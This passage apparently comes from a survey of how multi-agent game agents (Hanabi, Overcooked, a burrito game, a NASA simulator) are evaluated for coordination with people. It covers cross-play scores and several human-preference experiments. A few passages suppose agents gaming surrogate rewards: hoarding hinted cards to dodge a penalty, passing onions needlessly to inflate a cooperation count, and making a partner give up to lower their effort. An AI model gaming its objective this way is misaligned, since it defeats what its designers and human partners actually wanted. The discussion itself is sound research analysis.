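A smaller game shows how Off-Belief Learning differs from self-play. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a lamp for free, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also leave the game for a small reward. In ten self-play runs, the agents learned to signal the animal with the lamp and earned 10 points with copies of themselves. When agents from different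 runs were paired, about half the pairs lost 10 points because "on" meant cat to one agent and dog to the other. Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

The 2021 paper proves that each starting policy leads to exactly one π₁ (for a fixed amount of randomness in choosing moves), so in principle separate runs end up with the same policy. The proof applies only to games in which players take turns. In games with a single simultaneous choice, such as the lever game, Off-Belief Learning is identical to self-play. Developers can repeat the procedure with the trained policy as the new π₀. A level 2 agent then assumes that its partner's hints came from a level 1 agent, which tends to hint at useful cards, so it infers that a hinted card is probably useful.

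*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) takes the opposite approach and trains the agent with many conventions. In training, the partner receives a hidden input that sets its style of play, and the agent has to infer this input from the partner's moves. The agent earns reward for the game score and for identifying the style correctly, so the partner has to learn recognizably different styles and the agent has to play well with each of them. The styles need not resemble those of people, because any set that the agent can tell apart satisfies the objective.

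### Scores in Hanabi

To test Other-Play, Hu and colleagues started from a strong self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They trained agents with and without Other-Play, and with and without an extra task in which the network predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. For each combination, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and every pair played 10,000 games.

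| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, all 12 agents | Cross-play without the weakest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 21.1 |
| SAD with both | 24.1 | 22.1 | 22.5 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, even though the cross-play scores differ by nearly 20 points. The best-known comparison from this experiment, 3.0 for SAD against 22.5 for Other-Play, uses the first and last rows and omits the weakest agent. Other-Play doesn't account for all of this increase, because the prediction task alone raises the score to 21.1.

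Cross-play scores also depend on how much the agents in the test differ. Yu and colleagues trained ten SAD agents with different seeds and measured a cross-play score of 14.1, far above the 2.5 that Hu and colleagues found with four network designs. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, adding Other-Play lowered the score to 11.4 and also lowered the scores of two other methods. With ten agents per method and standard errors of about one point, chance may explain part of these drops, but the benefit of Other-Play depends on the setup.

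Yu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why scores differ so much between pairs of agents. They paired 30 agents from three methods in all 900 combinations and measured how often the test partner made the move that the agent's training partner would have made in the same position. This similarity correlated with the score at 0.87 to 0.91. Cross-play scores therefore largely reflect how closely an agent's new partner resembles its training partner, which in these experiments was a copy of itself. When Yu and colleagues replaced a fifth of the partner's moves with random ones late in training, cross-play scores rose for all three methods, in one case from 7.7 to 11.4.

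### From "cheap proxy" to "best predictor"

Hu and colleagues argued that agents that fail with other runs of their own training method are unlikely to succeed with agents from other methods, "let alone humans". They therefore called cross-play "a cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human partners and considered a high score necessary for success with them. On this argument, a high score doesn't prove that people can play with a method's agents. Their comparison included a self-play agent that averaged 21.0 with agents from other seeds, and people scored far lower with it than with the Other-Play agent.

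A year later, Hu and colleagues made a stronger claim in the Off-Belief paper. They wrote that its gains in zero-shot coordination (ZSC), measured by cross-play, carried over to coordination with humans, "validating the 'ZSC hypothesis'". Their evidence came from tests with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate the moves in records of human games, and no people took part. They also tested their agents with Rank Bot, one of their Other-Play agents, and with Color Bot, a similar agent that had received extra reward for colour hints early in training. The table gives average scores over five training runs, except for SAD, for which the paper used the 12 agents from 2020.

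| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| K-level reasoning | 17.0 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
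| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

Other-Play agents from different training runs work well together because they all learn to use rank hints as the signal to play a card. This raises their cross-play score, but it doesn't help them play with a partner who uses colour hints for this. K-level reasoning, which trains each level to play with the level below, scores lower than Other-Play in cross-play but higher with Clone Bot.

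These averages show how well each score predicts the score with Clone Bot. Across the seven methods, the correlation is −0.13 for self-play, 0.90 for cross-play and 0.94 for the average score with Rank Bot and Color Bot. Much of this pattern comes from SAD, which fails with everyone. Without it, the correlations are 0.16, 0.46 and 0.76. These figures are only suggestive, because there are just seven methods and four of them are versions of one. They fit the view of the MIT Lincoln Laboratory team behind Any-Play that inter-algorithm cross-play best predicts how an agent would do with people.

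The laboratory's researchers argued that the other two scores "can be misleading and artificially boost the apparent performance of some algorithms". They tested Any-Play with more than 100 Hanabi agents produced by other algorithms, in millions of two-player games. Teams with an Any-Play agent scored higher than all other teams of dissimilar partners. No people played in this test either, and the researchers regarded the link to human preference as unproven.

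The inter-algorithm test may also be too strict. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) argues that, at least in Hanabi, it is unreasonable to expect a single algorithm to play well with every expert partner from the first game. Two experts with different conventions will misread each other however good they are. The paper therefore proposes measuring how quickly an agent adapts to a new partner. An agent that starts badly but learns a person's habits within a few games might be a better partner than one that starts moderately well and never changes, but ordinary cross-play scores would rank the first agent lower.

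### Do different seeds stand in for different programmers?

Researchers originally meant cross-play to simulate pairing agents that separate teams had built from the same description of a method, but nearly all researchers run a single program with different seeds instead. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues published a test of whether this shortcut distorts the results.

Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers had recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as the type of network, the initial weights and whether the learning rate fell over time. They trained each version with eight seeds, producing 176 agents. They then discarded eleven versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play, so that they would not mistake poor play for a failure to coordinate. Agents from the other eleven versions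 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second average, 4.75 to 4.94, lies within the interval for the first, 4.61 to 5.17.

For this method and game, changing the seed seems about as informative as changing the implementation. But one team wrote all the versions, so the test could not show how independent programmers might interpret an ambiguous description. Another reason for caution is that in the 2020 Hanabi results, SAD agents with Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly when they had the simplest network design, but developed different strategies when they had larger networks. And even if changing the seed were a perfect substitute for changing the implementation, it would still only test agents with other programs, not with people.

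### Choosing the test partners

If scores depend so heavily on the partners, evaluators can try to choose them systematically. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure for this and tries it in Overcooked and a football simulator.

They begin by training partners with different tastes. Each partner maximizes

r + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where r is the normal game reward, each e records whether a certain event has just happened, and each w sets how much this partner likes or dislikes the event. One event might be putting an ingredient in a pot, for example. The normal reward stays in the sum so that no partner learns to sabotage the game. Alongside each partner, a second agent learns to play with it as well as possible, using only the normal reward. This is the partner's best response.

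Wang and colleagues then pick a varied subset of partners. Two partners can behave differently and still require the same response, so the second adds little to the test. The researchers therefore compare the best responses to the partners. They count the events in each best response's games, build a table of how similar the responses are, and look for the subset of partners whose table has the largest determinant. The determinant falls to zero if two responses have the same profile of events, so this search favours partners that require different skills. They also add earlier, weaker versions of the chosen partners.

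Finally, they divide the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. Suppose an agent earns 80 points with a skilled partner when 100 were possible, and 18 with a clumsy one when 20 were possible. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.9, so the clumsy partner counts as much as the skilled one. The overall score is the average of the middle half of these ratios.

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by score in two Overcooked kitchens, using several kinds of test partner. They then compared these rankings with those from games with people. The table gives the correlations.

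| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Programs that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ZSC-Eval partners did best overall, but the correlation is based on only five methods. Self-play training ranked last with every kind of partner, including people, so the rankings could differ only in the order of the other four methods. Ordering those four at random would give a correlation of at least 0.90 one time in six, and 1.00 one time in 24. The result for self-play partners in Counter Circuit is still worrying, because researchers often use such partners, and the method that ranked first with them came fourth with people. ZSC-Eval also depends on the designer's list of events, so a human habit that isn't on the list may never appear in the test.

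### Strangers in training and in testing

Using cross-play as a surrogate objective creates another problem, because an agent can maximize its score with a set of partners only by training with them, and then they are no longer strangers. The score can keep rising while the agent's performance with other partners stays the same or falls. Other-Play avoids this by training with relabelled copies and Any-Play by training with hidden styles, and both keep the cross-play score for the test. But the test partners can still resemble the training partners too closely.

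Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured this effect in a simulated moon landing. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The researchers trained agents for the main engine with four kinds of partner:

- programs with human-like reaction delays and limits on perception
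- a population of other trained agents
- trained agents together with their earlier, weaker versions (an adaptation of fictitious co-play, the method of Strouse and colleagues)
- a single partner that learned alongside the agent

They then tested ten agents of each type with new partners of all four kinds, over 96,000 episodes.

| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the three other kinds | Average over all four kinds |
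|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed and limited programs | 203.4 | 266.6 | 250.8 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 | 251.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 244.4 |
| Single co-learning partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | 227.7 |

The fictitious co-play agents scored highest when each type of agent was tested with the kind of partner it had trained with, and the agents trained with delayed partners scored lowest. With the other three kinds of partner, the agents trained with delayed partners scored highest. This reversal partly reflects the difficulty of the delayed partners, with whom every type of agent scored worst. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents only on partners that neither had trained with, the scores of the agents trained with delayed partners did not differ significantly from those of the population and fictitious co-play agents. These figures don't show which of the three would work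 best with people.

All these scores measure compatibility among programs. They can expose an agent that plays well only with copies of itself, which makes them useful for rejecting agents before people spend time on them. But a test program doesn't get confused, lose trust or dislike its partner. One agent could earn 20 points with it through hints that a person would find obvious, and another could earn the same score through hints that a person would find baffling.

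Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely check directly whether cross-play rankings predict coordination with real people. They planned a study to do so but had not yet run it when their paper appeared in October 2026. One hundred participants are to play 20 episodes with each of four types of agent, plus 20 alone before and 20 alone afterwards, for about 20 minutes of play in total. Each type will be represented by ten separately trained agents, so that a single unusually good training run cannot decide the result. Participants will also rank the agents by preference and say whether each one adapted to their intentions, so the researchers can compare cross-play scores with both team scores and how much people liked the agents.

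## Controlled experiments with human partners: team score against preference

Developers use cross-play scores to predict how an agent will score with people, and they often take a good score with people as a sign that people like the agent. Only experiments with human partners can test that last assumption. Researchers have the same people play with several agents, record the team scores and ask which partner they preferred. If scores and preferences rank the agents in the same order, developers only need a surrogate that predicts scores with people. Otherwise, the surrogate has to capture something the score leaves out.

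### Hanabi: similar scores and a clear favourite

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2021) compared the strongest learned Hanabi agent of the time with the strongest rule-based one. The learned agent, Other-Play, had the highest published cross-play score. The rule-based agent, SmartBot, averages 23.0 when it plays with a copy of itself. SmartBot's programmer had not designed it for unfamiliar partners, so the researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

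Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, for a total of 174 games. The experiment was single-blind, and the researchers varied which agent came first. After every game, participants rated 12 statements, and at the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. Sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Each participant received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50.

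The researchers analysed the scores with a regression that allowed for differences between participants, their experience and the order of the games. They found no significant difference between the agents (p = 0.71). Scores rose from the first three games to the last three, as people got used to playing with the agents. With only 29 participants, the result doesn't prove that the agents were equally good. One person's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points over three games, and variation this large could hide a modest difference in the averages.

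The preferences were much clearer, with participants favouring SmartBot on seven of the eight comparisons. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and found it more reliable. They also thought it had a better grasp of the game and was the better Hanabi player, although the scores did not show this. The question about mental workload had no clear winner.

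Within single games, the team score was a weak surrogate for people's impressions. It had a correlation of about 0.28 with agreement with each of two statements, that the team was playing well and that the game had gone well, so it accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in either answer. It did not correlate significantly with how well people thought the agent itself was playing.

Participants' trust ratings after each game did not differ significantly between the agents, but the direct comparison at the end favoured SmartBot. A developer who had collected only the per-game ratings might have concluded that people trusted both agents equally.

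### Experts and high scorers

Siu and colleagues split the participants by how strongly they agreed that they were experienced in Hanabi. The 19 "experts" chose 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale, and the 10 "novices" chose 5 or less. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but experts rated Other-Play lower on five statements:

- the team is playing well
- the agent and I have good teamwork
- I understand the agent's intentions
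- the agent does not understand my intentions (where experts agreed more)
- I feel comfortable playing with this agent

The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation for the first statement and more than one standard deviation for each of the others. The researchers explain it using the psychologist Gary Klein's account of expert decisions, in which experts recognize a familiar type of situation and act on what has worked before. Experts can't use that knowledge when a partner's moves fit no familiar pattern.

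As further support, the researchers point out that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot. This argument is weak because the correlations were 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for Other-Play, a difference chance could easily produce. The difference in ratings is much better established, and it means that a surrogate fitted to novices' opinions could miss the objections of experts, whom the researchers expect to be among the first users of such systems at work.

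Some participants scored far higher with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot. The table lists the three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, followed by the participant with the highest combined total.

| Participant | Three games with Other-Play | Three games with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | strongest possible |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | strongest possible |
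| 20 | 70 | 35 | strongest possible |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | one step below the strongest |

Participant 20 averaged 23.3 points a game with Other-Play and 11.7 with SmartBot. These four people stand out because of their high scores with Other-Play, so they don't represent the whole group. Three of them also played with SmartBot second, which may have helped SmartBot because their memory of it was fresher. But practice usually raised scores in the second block, so this order should have reduced Other-Play's scoring lead for those three. The four participants' answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply prefer the partner they score more with.

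After the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Other-Play assumes a partner who is also optimized for playing with strangers, but human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong. A person would have to watch the agent for a long time to understand its remaining odd conventions.

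### Penalizing moves that break trust

Siu and colleagues suggest changing the reward so that it penalizes "trust-breaking" moves more heavily. One can write this as

r = r_task − λ · b

where b is 1 when the agent makes such a move and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This would give the agent a surrogate objective that needs no person during training and arrives immediately after the move.

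The difficulty is defining b. The researchers don't list the moves that should count, but the complaint about wasted hints suggests one: discarding a card that the partner has just marked as useful. A program can detect this from the game record. But an agent could avoid the penalty by keeping every hinted card and never playing it, which would also annoy its partner, so the list would have to cover likely evasions too. The researchers also propose a logic filter to stop a learned agent from making obvious mistakes. They tested neither idea in this experiment.

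### Overcooked: the highest scorer was also the favourite

In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues found that score and preference mostly agreed. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains an agent in two stages. In the first stage, they trained 32 agents in self-play that differed only in their random seed, and saved three versions of each:

1. the untrained version, which acts more or less at random
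2. the version that had reached half of its final reward
3. the fully trained version

In the second stage, a new agent trained with all 96 versions, playing with a randomly chosen one in each episode. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. Partners from different seeds had different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring. The earlier versions, which required no extra training, added partners with different levels of skill.

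Training with weaker partners was essential. When paired with a program that imitated people, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per episode, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with fully trained partners alone. When paired with untrained partners, the team made 8.6 deliveries, but only 1.0 if the agent had trained without the weaker partners. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the imitation program from 8.4 to 10.6, and using 128 added almost nothing.

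Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute episodes with agents from five training methods: fictitious co-play, the version of it without weaker partners, self-play, population play (32 agents that train with one another) and behavioural cloning play (an agent that trains with a program imitating recorded human games). Each participant compared partners ten times, for a total of 1,140 comparisons.

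Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, and participants also preferred it to the others. The evidence for the preference was weaker, since every difference in deliveries had a p-value below 0.001 but the preference over behavioural cloning play was only just significant (p = 0.047). In two of the five kitchens, participants sometimes preferred a different agent, even though teams with fictitious co-play delivered at least as many soups there.

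Scores also did not predict one of the preferences. People made about the same number of deliveries with the population-play agent as with the behavioural-cloning agent (the difference was not significant), but they clearly preferred the behavioural-cloning agent (p = 0.003). Training with an imitation of people may have given that agent habits that people liked but that did not raise the score. The experiment did not identify those habits.

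The payment scheme may have strengthened the link between score and preference, because a partner who helped participants deliver more soups also earned them more money. Participants received a base payment of $4.00 plus $0.10 for every soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups a session, so more than half of their pay depended on deliveries. The only such incentive for the Hanabi participants was a single $50 prize.

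The two games also differ in how a bad partner affects the team. In Overcooked, a cook who stands in the way irritates the other player and delays the soup. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved away. The fictitious co-play agent spent the most time moving in all but one of the kitchens, which suggests fewer collisions. In the kitchens with two pots, it used both about as evenly as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. In Hanabi, an agent can use its partner's hints well and still puzzle the partner with its moves. Score and preference may therefore agree more closely in games where the behaviour that annoys people also lowers the score.

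### A partner that predicts what people will do

Most people also preferred the highest-scoring agent in a more recent comparison of three learned agents. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied a cooking game in which two players make burritos. Each player sees only the seven-by-seven cells around their own character, so the partner is often out of sight.

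Yang and colleagues' agent, PIP, combines two ideas. The first is to train it with partners created by a generative network. This network learns from recorded games to compress a style of play into a short list of numbers, and then produces new partners from new lists. Different styles can look the same from one player's limited view, so they trained a teacher network on both players' combined views, and then trained a second network to reproduce the teacher's distinctions from one player's view.

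The second idea is to have the agent estimate what it cannot see. One part of its network predicts where the partner is now and where it will be up to 20 steps later. Another predicts the partner's next few actions and its longer-term habits. The agent uses these predictions to choose its move. It still maximizes the game reward, with some extra reward early in training for useful intermediate steps. The prediction network learns from a separate measure of its errors, so the agent earns no reward for predicting well or for satisfying human preferences.

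Sixty-six people each played three two-minute episodes in random order, one with PIP and one with each of two earlier agents, GAMMA and GOAT. GAMMA also trains with partners from a generative network, and GOAT adds a second network that searches for the generated partners that the agent coordinates with worst. Participants did not know which agent was which. After each episode they filled in a questionnaire, which the researchers used to calculate ratings out of 7. At the end, participants ranked the three agents.

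| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| Coordination | 3.68 | 3.26 | 5.01 |
| Predictability | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Adaptability | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Dividing roles well | 3.09 | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Subjective experience | 3.33 | 3.13 | 5.02 |
| Overall | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

PIP scored highest, and 73 percent of the participants ranked it first. Its advantage over each of the other agents was statistically significant for score, ranking and all six ratings. GOAT had a slightly higher average score than GAMMA but lower ratings in every category. The standard errors of their scores are almost 20 points each, so the 15-point difference may be due to chance. Score therefore seems to have predicted preference only when the difference in score was large.

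People rated PIP above the midpoint of 4 in every category, but rated GAMMA and GOAT below it in every category, which a ranking alone would not show. Ranking above GAMMA or GOAT was therefore not a demanding test.

People played only with the complete version of PIP, so it isn't clear how much its predictions contributed to its popularity. Yang and colleagues did remove its components one at a time, but they measured the score with unfamiliar programs as partners, in one kitchen. PIP scored 249 in full, 182 without the predictions, and 163 without either component, a version that is the same as GAMMA. The screen also showed people the score during play, so they may have rated a partner highly because they could see that the team was doing well.

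### Scoring well without working together

The team's score also doesn't show how much each player contributed. If an agent stands idle and its human partner cooks all the soups, the team still gets the points. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, proposes measuring how much the players rely on each other's actions.

They describe every action by the conditions that must hold before it and the changes it makes. Picking up an onion from the counter, for example, requires an onion to be there, and putting one down meets this condition. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action creates a condition that the other player's action needs. Such a pair counts as constructive if it passes two further tests:

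- The object ends up contributing to the goal, for instance as part of a delivered soup.
- The object does not go round in a loop. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

The second test stops two cooks from raising the count by passing an onion back and forth.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with agents from four training methods in two Overcooked kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make a soup alone, although passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it. COLE, MEP and HSP are other methods that train an agent with a varied population of partners.

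| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive pairs | Human offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive pairs | Human offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

An offer here is an action the agent could have built on, such as placing an onion within the agent's reach. Across teams, score and constructive pairs correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation only where the task requires cooperation.

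The higher correlation follows almost directly from the kitchen's layout. For each soup, one cook has to pass three onions and a dish across the counter, which makes four constructive pairs. If a soup earns the usual 20 points, that is one pair for every five points, and the averages in the table closely match this ratio. In Forced Coordination, the measure therefore adds almost no information beyond the score. It does add some in Counter Circuit, where the correlation is 0.19 across teams but 0.79 across the four agents' averages, although four agents are too few to establish a pattern.

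Biswas and colleagues did not ask whether people preferred the agents that cooperated more. Some people probably would, since an agent that left 98 percent of offers untouched would frustrate someone who likes to hand over tomatoes and plates. Those who want each cook to keep to one role might not mind. The measure also doesn't count staying out of the other cook's way as cooperation, so two cooks who each make their own soups without colliding would appear not to cooperate at all.

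As a surrogate objective, interdependence is easy to calculate and an agent can learn from it. Biswas and colleagues trained agents with three of the methods on

r = r_task + 0.3 · r_teaming

where r_teaming measures the constructive pairs. Over five million steps, the number of constructive pairs rose, while the task score stayed about the same as in ordinary training. No people played with these agents. An agent trained this way might put every onion on the counter for its partner even when it is standing next to the pot. That would pass both tests for a constructive pair, and people might find it tiresome.

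### Trust, effort and performance can disagree

Anyone designing a surrogate for human judgement also has to specify which judgement it replaces. In the burrito game, all six ratings put the agents in the same order, possibly because people formed one general impression and repeated it. In other experiments, the ratings diverged.

Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, asked 19 people to handle four tasks at once in a NASA simulator. They kept a crosshair on a moving target, watched gauges and warning lights, regulated fuel tanks and responded to radio messages. An automated teammate could take over one task at a time. There were three versions:

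- A rule-based agent stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded.
- A learned agent had trained on records of nine earlier participants.
- A fine-tuned agent started from the learned one and continued to adapt to the current participant.

Each participant had two 52.5-minute sessions in random order, one with the rule-based agent and the other with one of the two learned agents. Every 7.5 minutes, participants rated their trust in the teammate and the effort the tasks required, each from 1 to 5.

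| | Rule-based | Learned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (higher is better) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Tracking error, in pixels | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failure rate, gauges and lights | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Failure rate, fuel | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Failure rate, radio | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |

The learned agent earned the most trust and required the least effort. On average, people trusted the fine-tuned agent slightly more than the rule-based one but found it more of a strain to work with. These differences are small, and only about half the participants worked with each learned agent, so the order of these two agents could easily change in a larger experiment.

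The performance figures don't produce a single ranking either. The learned agent was best at tracking and monitoring, the rule-based agent at managing fuel, and the fine-tuned agent at the radio task. Whether the most trusted agent also performed best therefore depends on how much weight each task gets. Trust in all three agents fell when the workload was heaviest.

Low effort can be a bad sign. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, some participants reported little mental workload with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and given up trying to work with it. An agent trained to minimize its partner's effort could therefore succeed by making the partner stop caring about the game. A surrogate based on workload would need to include a way to tell whether the agent has made the game easier or the person has given up, for example by checking whether the person still gives useful hints.

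### Limits of the comparisons

The table summarizes the experiments in which people judged the agents.

| Experiment | People | Agents | Play with each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, Hanabi | 29 | 2 | three games |
| Strouse and colleagues, Overcooked | 114 | 5 | about four minutes |
| Yang and colleagues, burrito game | 66 | 3 | two minutes |
| Singh and colleagues, NASA simulator | 19 | 3, of which each person met 2 | 52.5 minutes |

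Except in the simulator, these ratings are first impressions. Hanabi scores rose noticeably within six games. After fifty games with Other-Play, someone might have learned to read its hints and liked it more, or might have liked it less once they were sure it would never learn to read theirs. A surrogate that predicts ratings after a few minutes may not predict whether people would still choose the agent after a month.

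Most of the participants were playing games, with little at stake. Siu and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as an attitude towards an agent under "uncertainty and vulnerability". A Hanabi player faces plenty of uncertainty, but misplaying a card has almost no consequences for them. People who depend on an agent at work might care more about results and forgive odd behaviour, or they might tolerate unpredictability even less. Most of the Hanabi players were also experienced, and their expectations about hints don't carry over to other tasks. Siu and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond Hanabi, but note that people who played the video game Dota 2 with successful learned agents had similar complaints.

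The small number of agents is the most serious limit on using these experiments to choose a surrogate. Adding participants makes estimates of how much people like each agent more precise, but it doesn't add agents to compare. With only two agents, the correlation between average score and average preference is always exactly 1 or −1, unless the agents tie on either measure. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the correlation has to exceed 0.997 with three agents, 0.88 with five and 0.63 with ten. All the Hanabi participants also appear to have played with the same trained copy of Other-Play, so they might have disliked it partly for habits that another training run wouldn't necessarily have produced.

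## Correlation studies: which measurements of an agent predict its ratings

Comparing two or three agents can't show which properties people respond to. In 2025, Siu and colleagues had people rate eight Hanabi agents and correlated the ratings with eleven measurements, hoping to find some that could be used in a reward function. Ten of the eleven don't require human players.

### Eight agents and 482 ratings

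The researchers collected publicly available Hanabi agents and had every pair play 125 games. They then picked eight agents whose measurements covered a wide range:

- RandomBot picks any legal move at random.
- SmartBot follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions.
- HolmesBot follows a different set of rules and draws inferences about its own hand.
- Other-Play and Any-Play are the learned agents that score best with other algorithms.
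- Three Off-Belief agents, of levels 1, 2 and 4, take hints more or less literally at level 1 and read more into them at higher levels.

They had to leave out agents trained on human games, because the developers had not released them.

The researchers recruited participants from a subject pool at MIT and university mailing lists. Of the 245 people who finished, 241 had complete records, and each rated two agents. Participants received $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a good reason to care about results. Ninety-three rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers added HolmesBot, Other-Play and the level 4 Off-Belief agent to the experiment late, so fewer people played with them.

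People rated RandomBot lowest, and Any-Play's ratings were also low. Other-Play and SmartBot received similar ratings. The Off-Belief agents were among the favourites, which showed that people could prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, a question the 2021 experiment had left open.

### The measurements

Four of the measurements are scores with people, in self-play, and in the two kinds of cross-play. Four others come from information theory and describe patterns in an agent's moves.

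Action entropy measures how varied the moves are:

H = −Σ p(x) · ln p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of moves of type x. A two-player game has 20 types: play or discard any of five cards, or hint at one of five colours or five ranks. Entropy ranges from 0, for an agent that always makes the same type of move, to ln 20 (about 3.00), for one that uses all 20 equally often.

Action-response entropy applies the same formula to the 400 possible pairs of a partner's move and the agent's reply.

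Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move a tells about the other player's next move b:

IC = Σ p(a, b) · ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

It is zero if the second move is independent of the first.

Context independence measures how closely each move goes with one particular circumstance:

CI = (1/|C|) · Σ p(m_c | c) · p(c | m_c)

C is a set of circumstances, such as "the partner has just hinted at this card", and m_c is the agent's most likely move in circumstance c. The two factors are the probability of m_c given c and the probability of c given m_c. Siu and colleagues sampled 500 circumstances by joining simple facts about the game with "and", "or" and "not". They expected people to prefer low values, because good players have to use 20 types of move in far more than 20 situations.

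The last three measurements are the rates of particular moves, averaged over n games:

F = (1/n) · Σ (turns on which the agent makes the move in game i) / (all the agent's turns in game i)

The published formula omits the division by n, but the published values are averages. The three moves are:

- G1, discarding a card that the agent knows it could play
- G2, playing a card that the agent knows will not fit, which costs the team a life
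- G3, playing a card that the agent knows will fit

In game theory, a move is dominated if some other move is better whatever the other players do. G1 and G2 are dominated if only the current turn counts, and a person can recognize them without planning ahead. G3 is the sensible counterpart, although a different move may sometimes be better in the long run.

The table gives the averages from games among AI agents.

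| Agent | Self-play | Inter-algorithm cross-play | Action entropy | Action-response entropy | IC | CI | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 4.11 | 0.02 | 0.101 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 4.27 | 0.45 | 0.118 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.105 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 0.44 | 0.107 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
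| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 4.69 | 0.36 | 0.105 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 4.76 | 0.16 | 0.103 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
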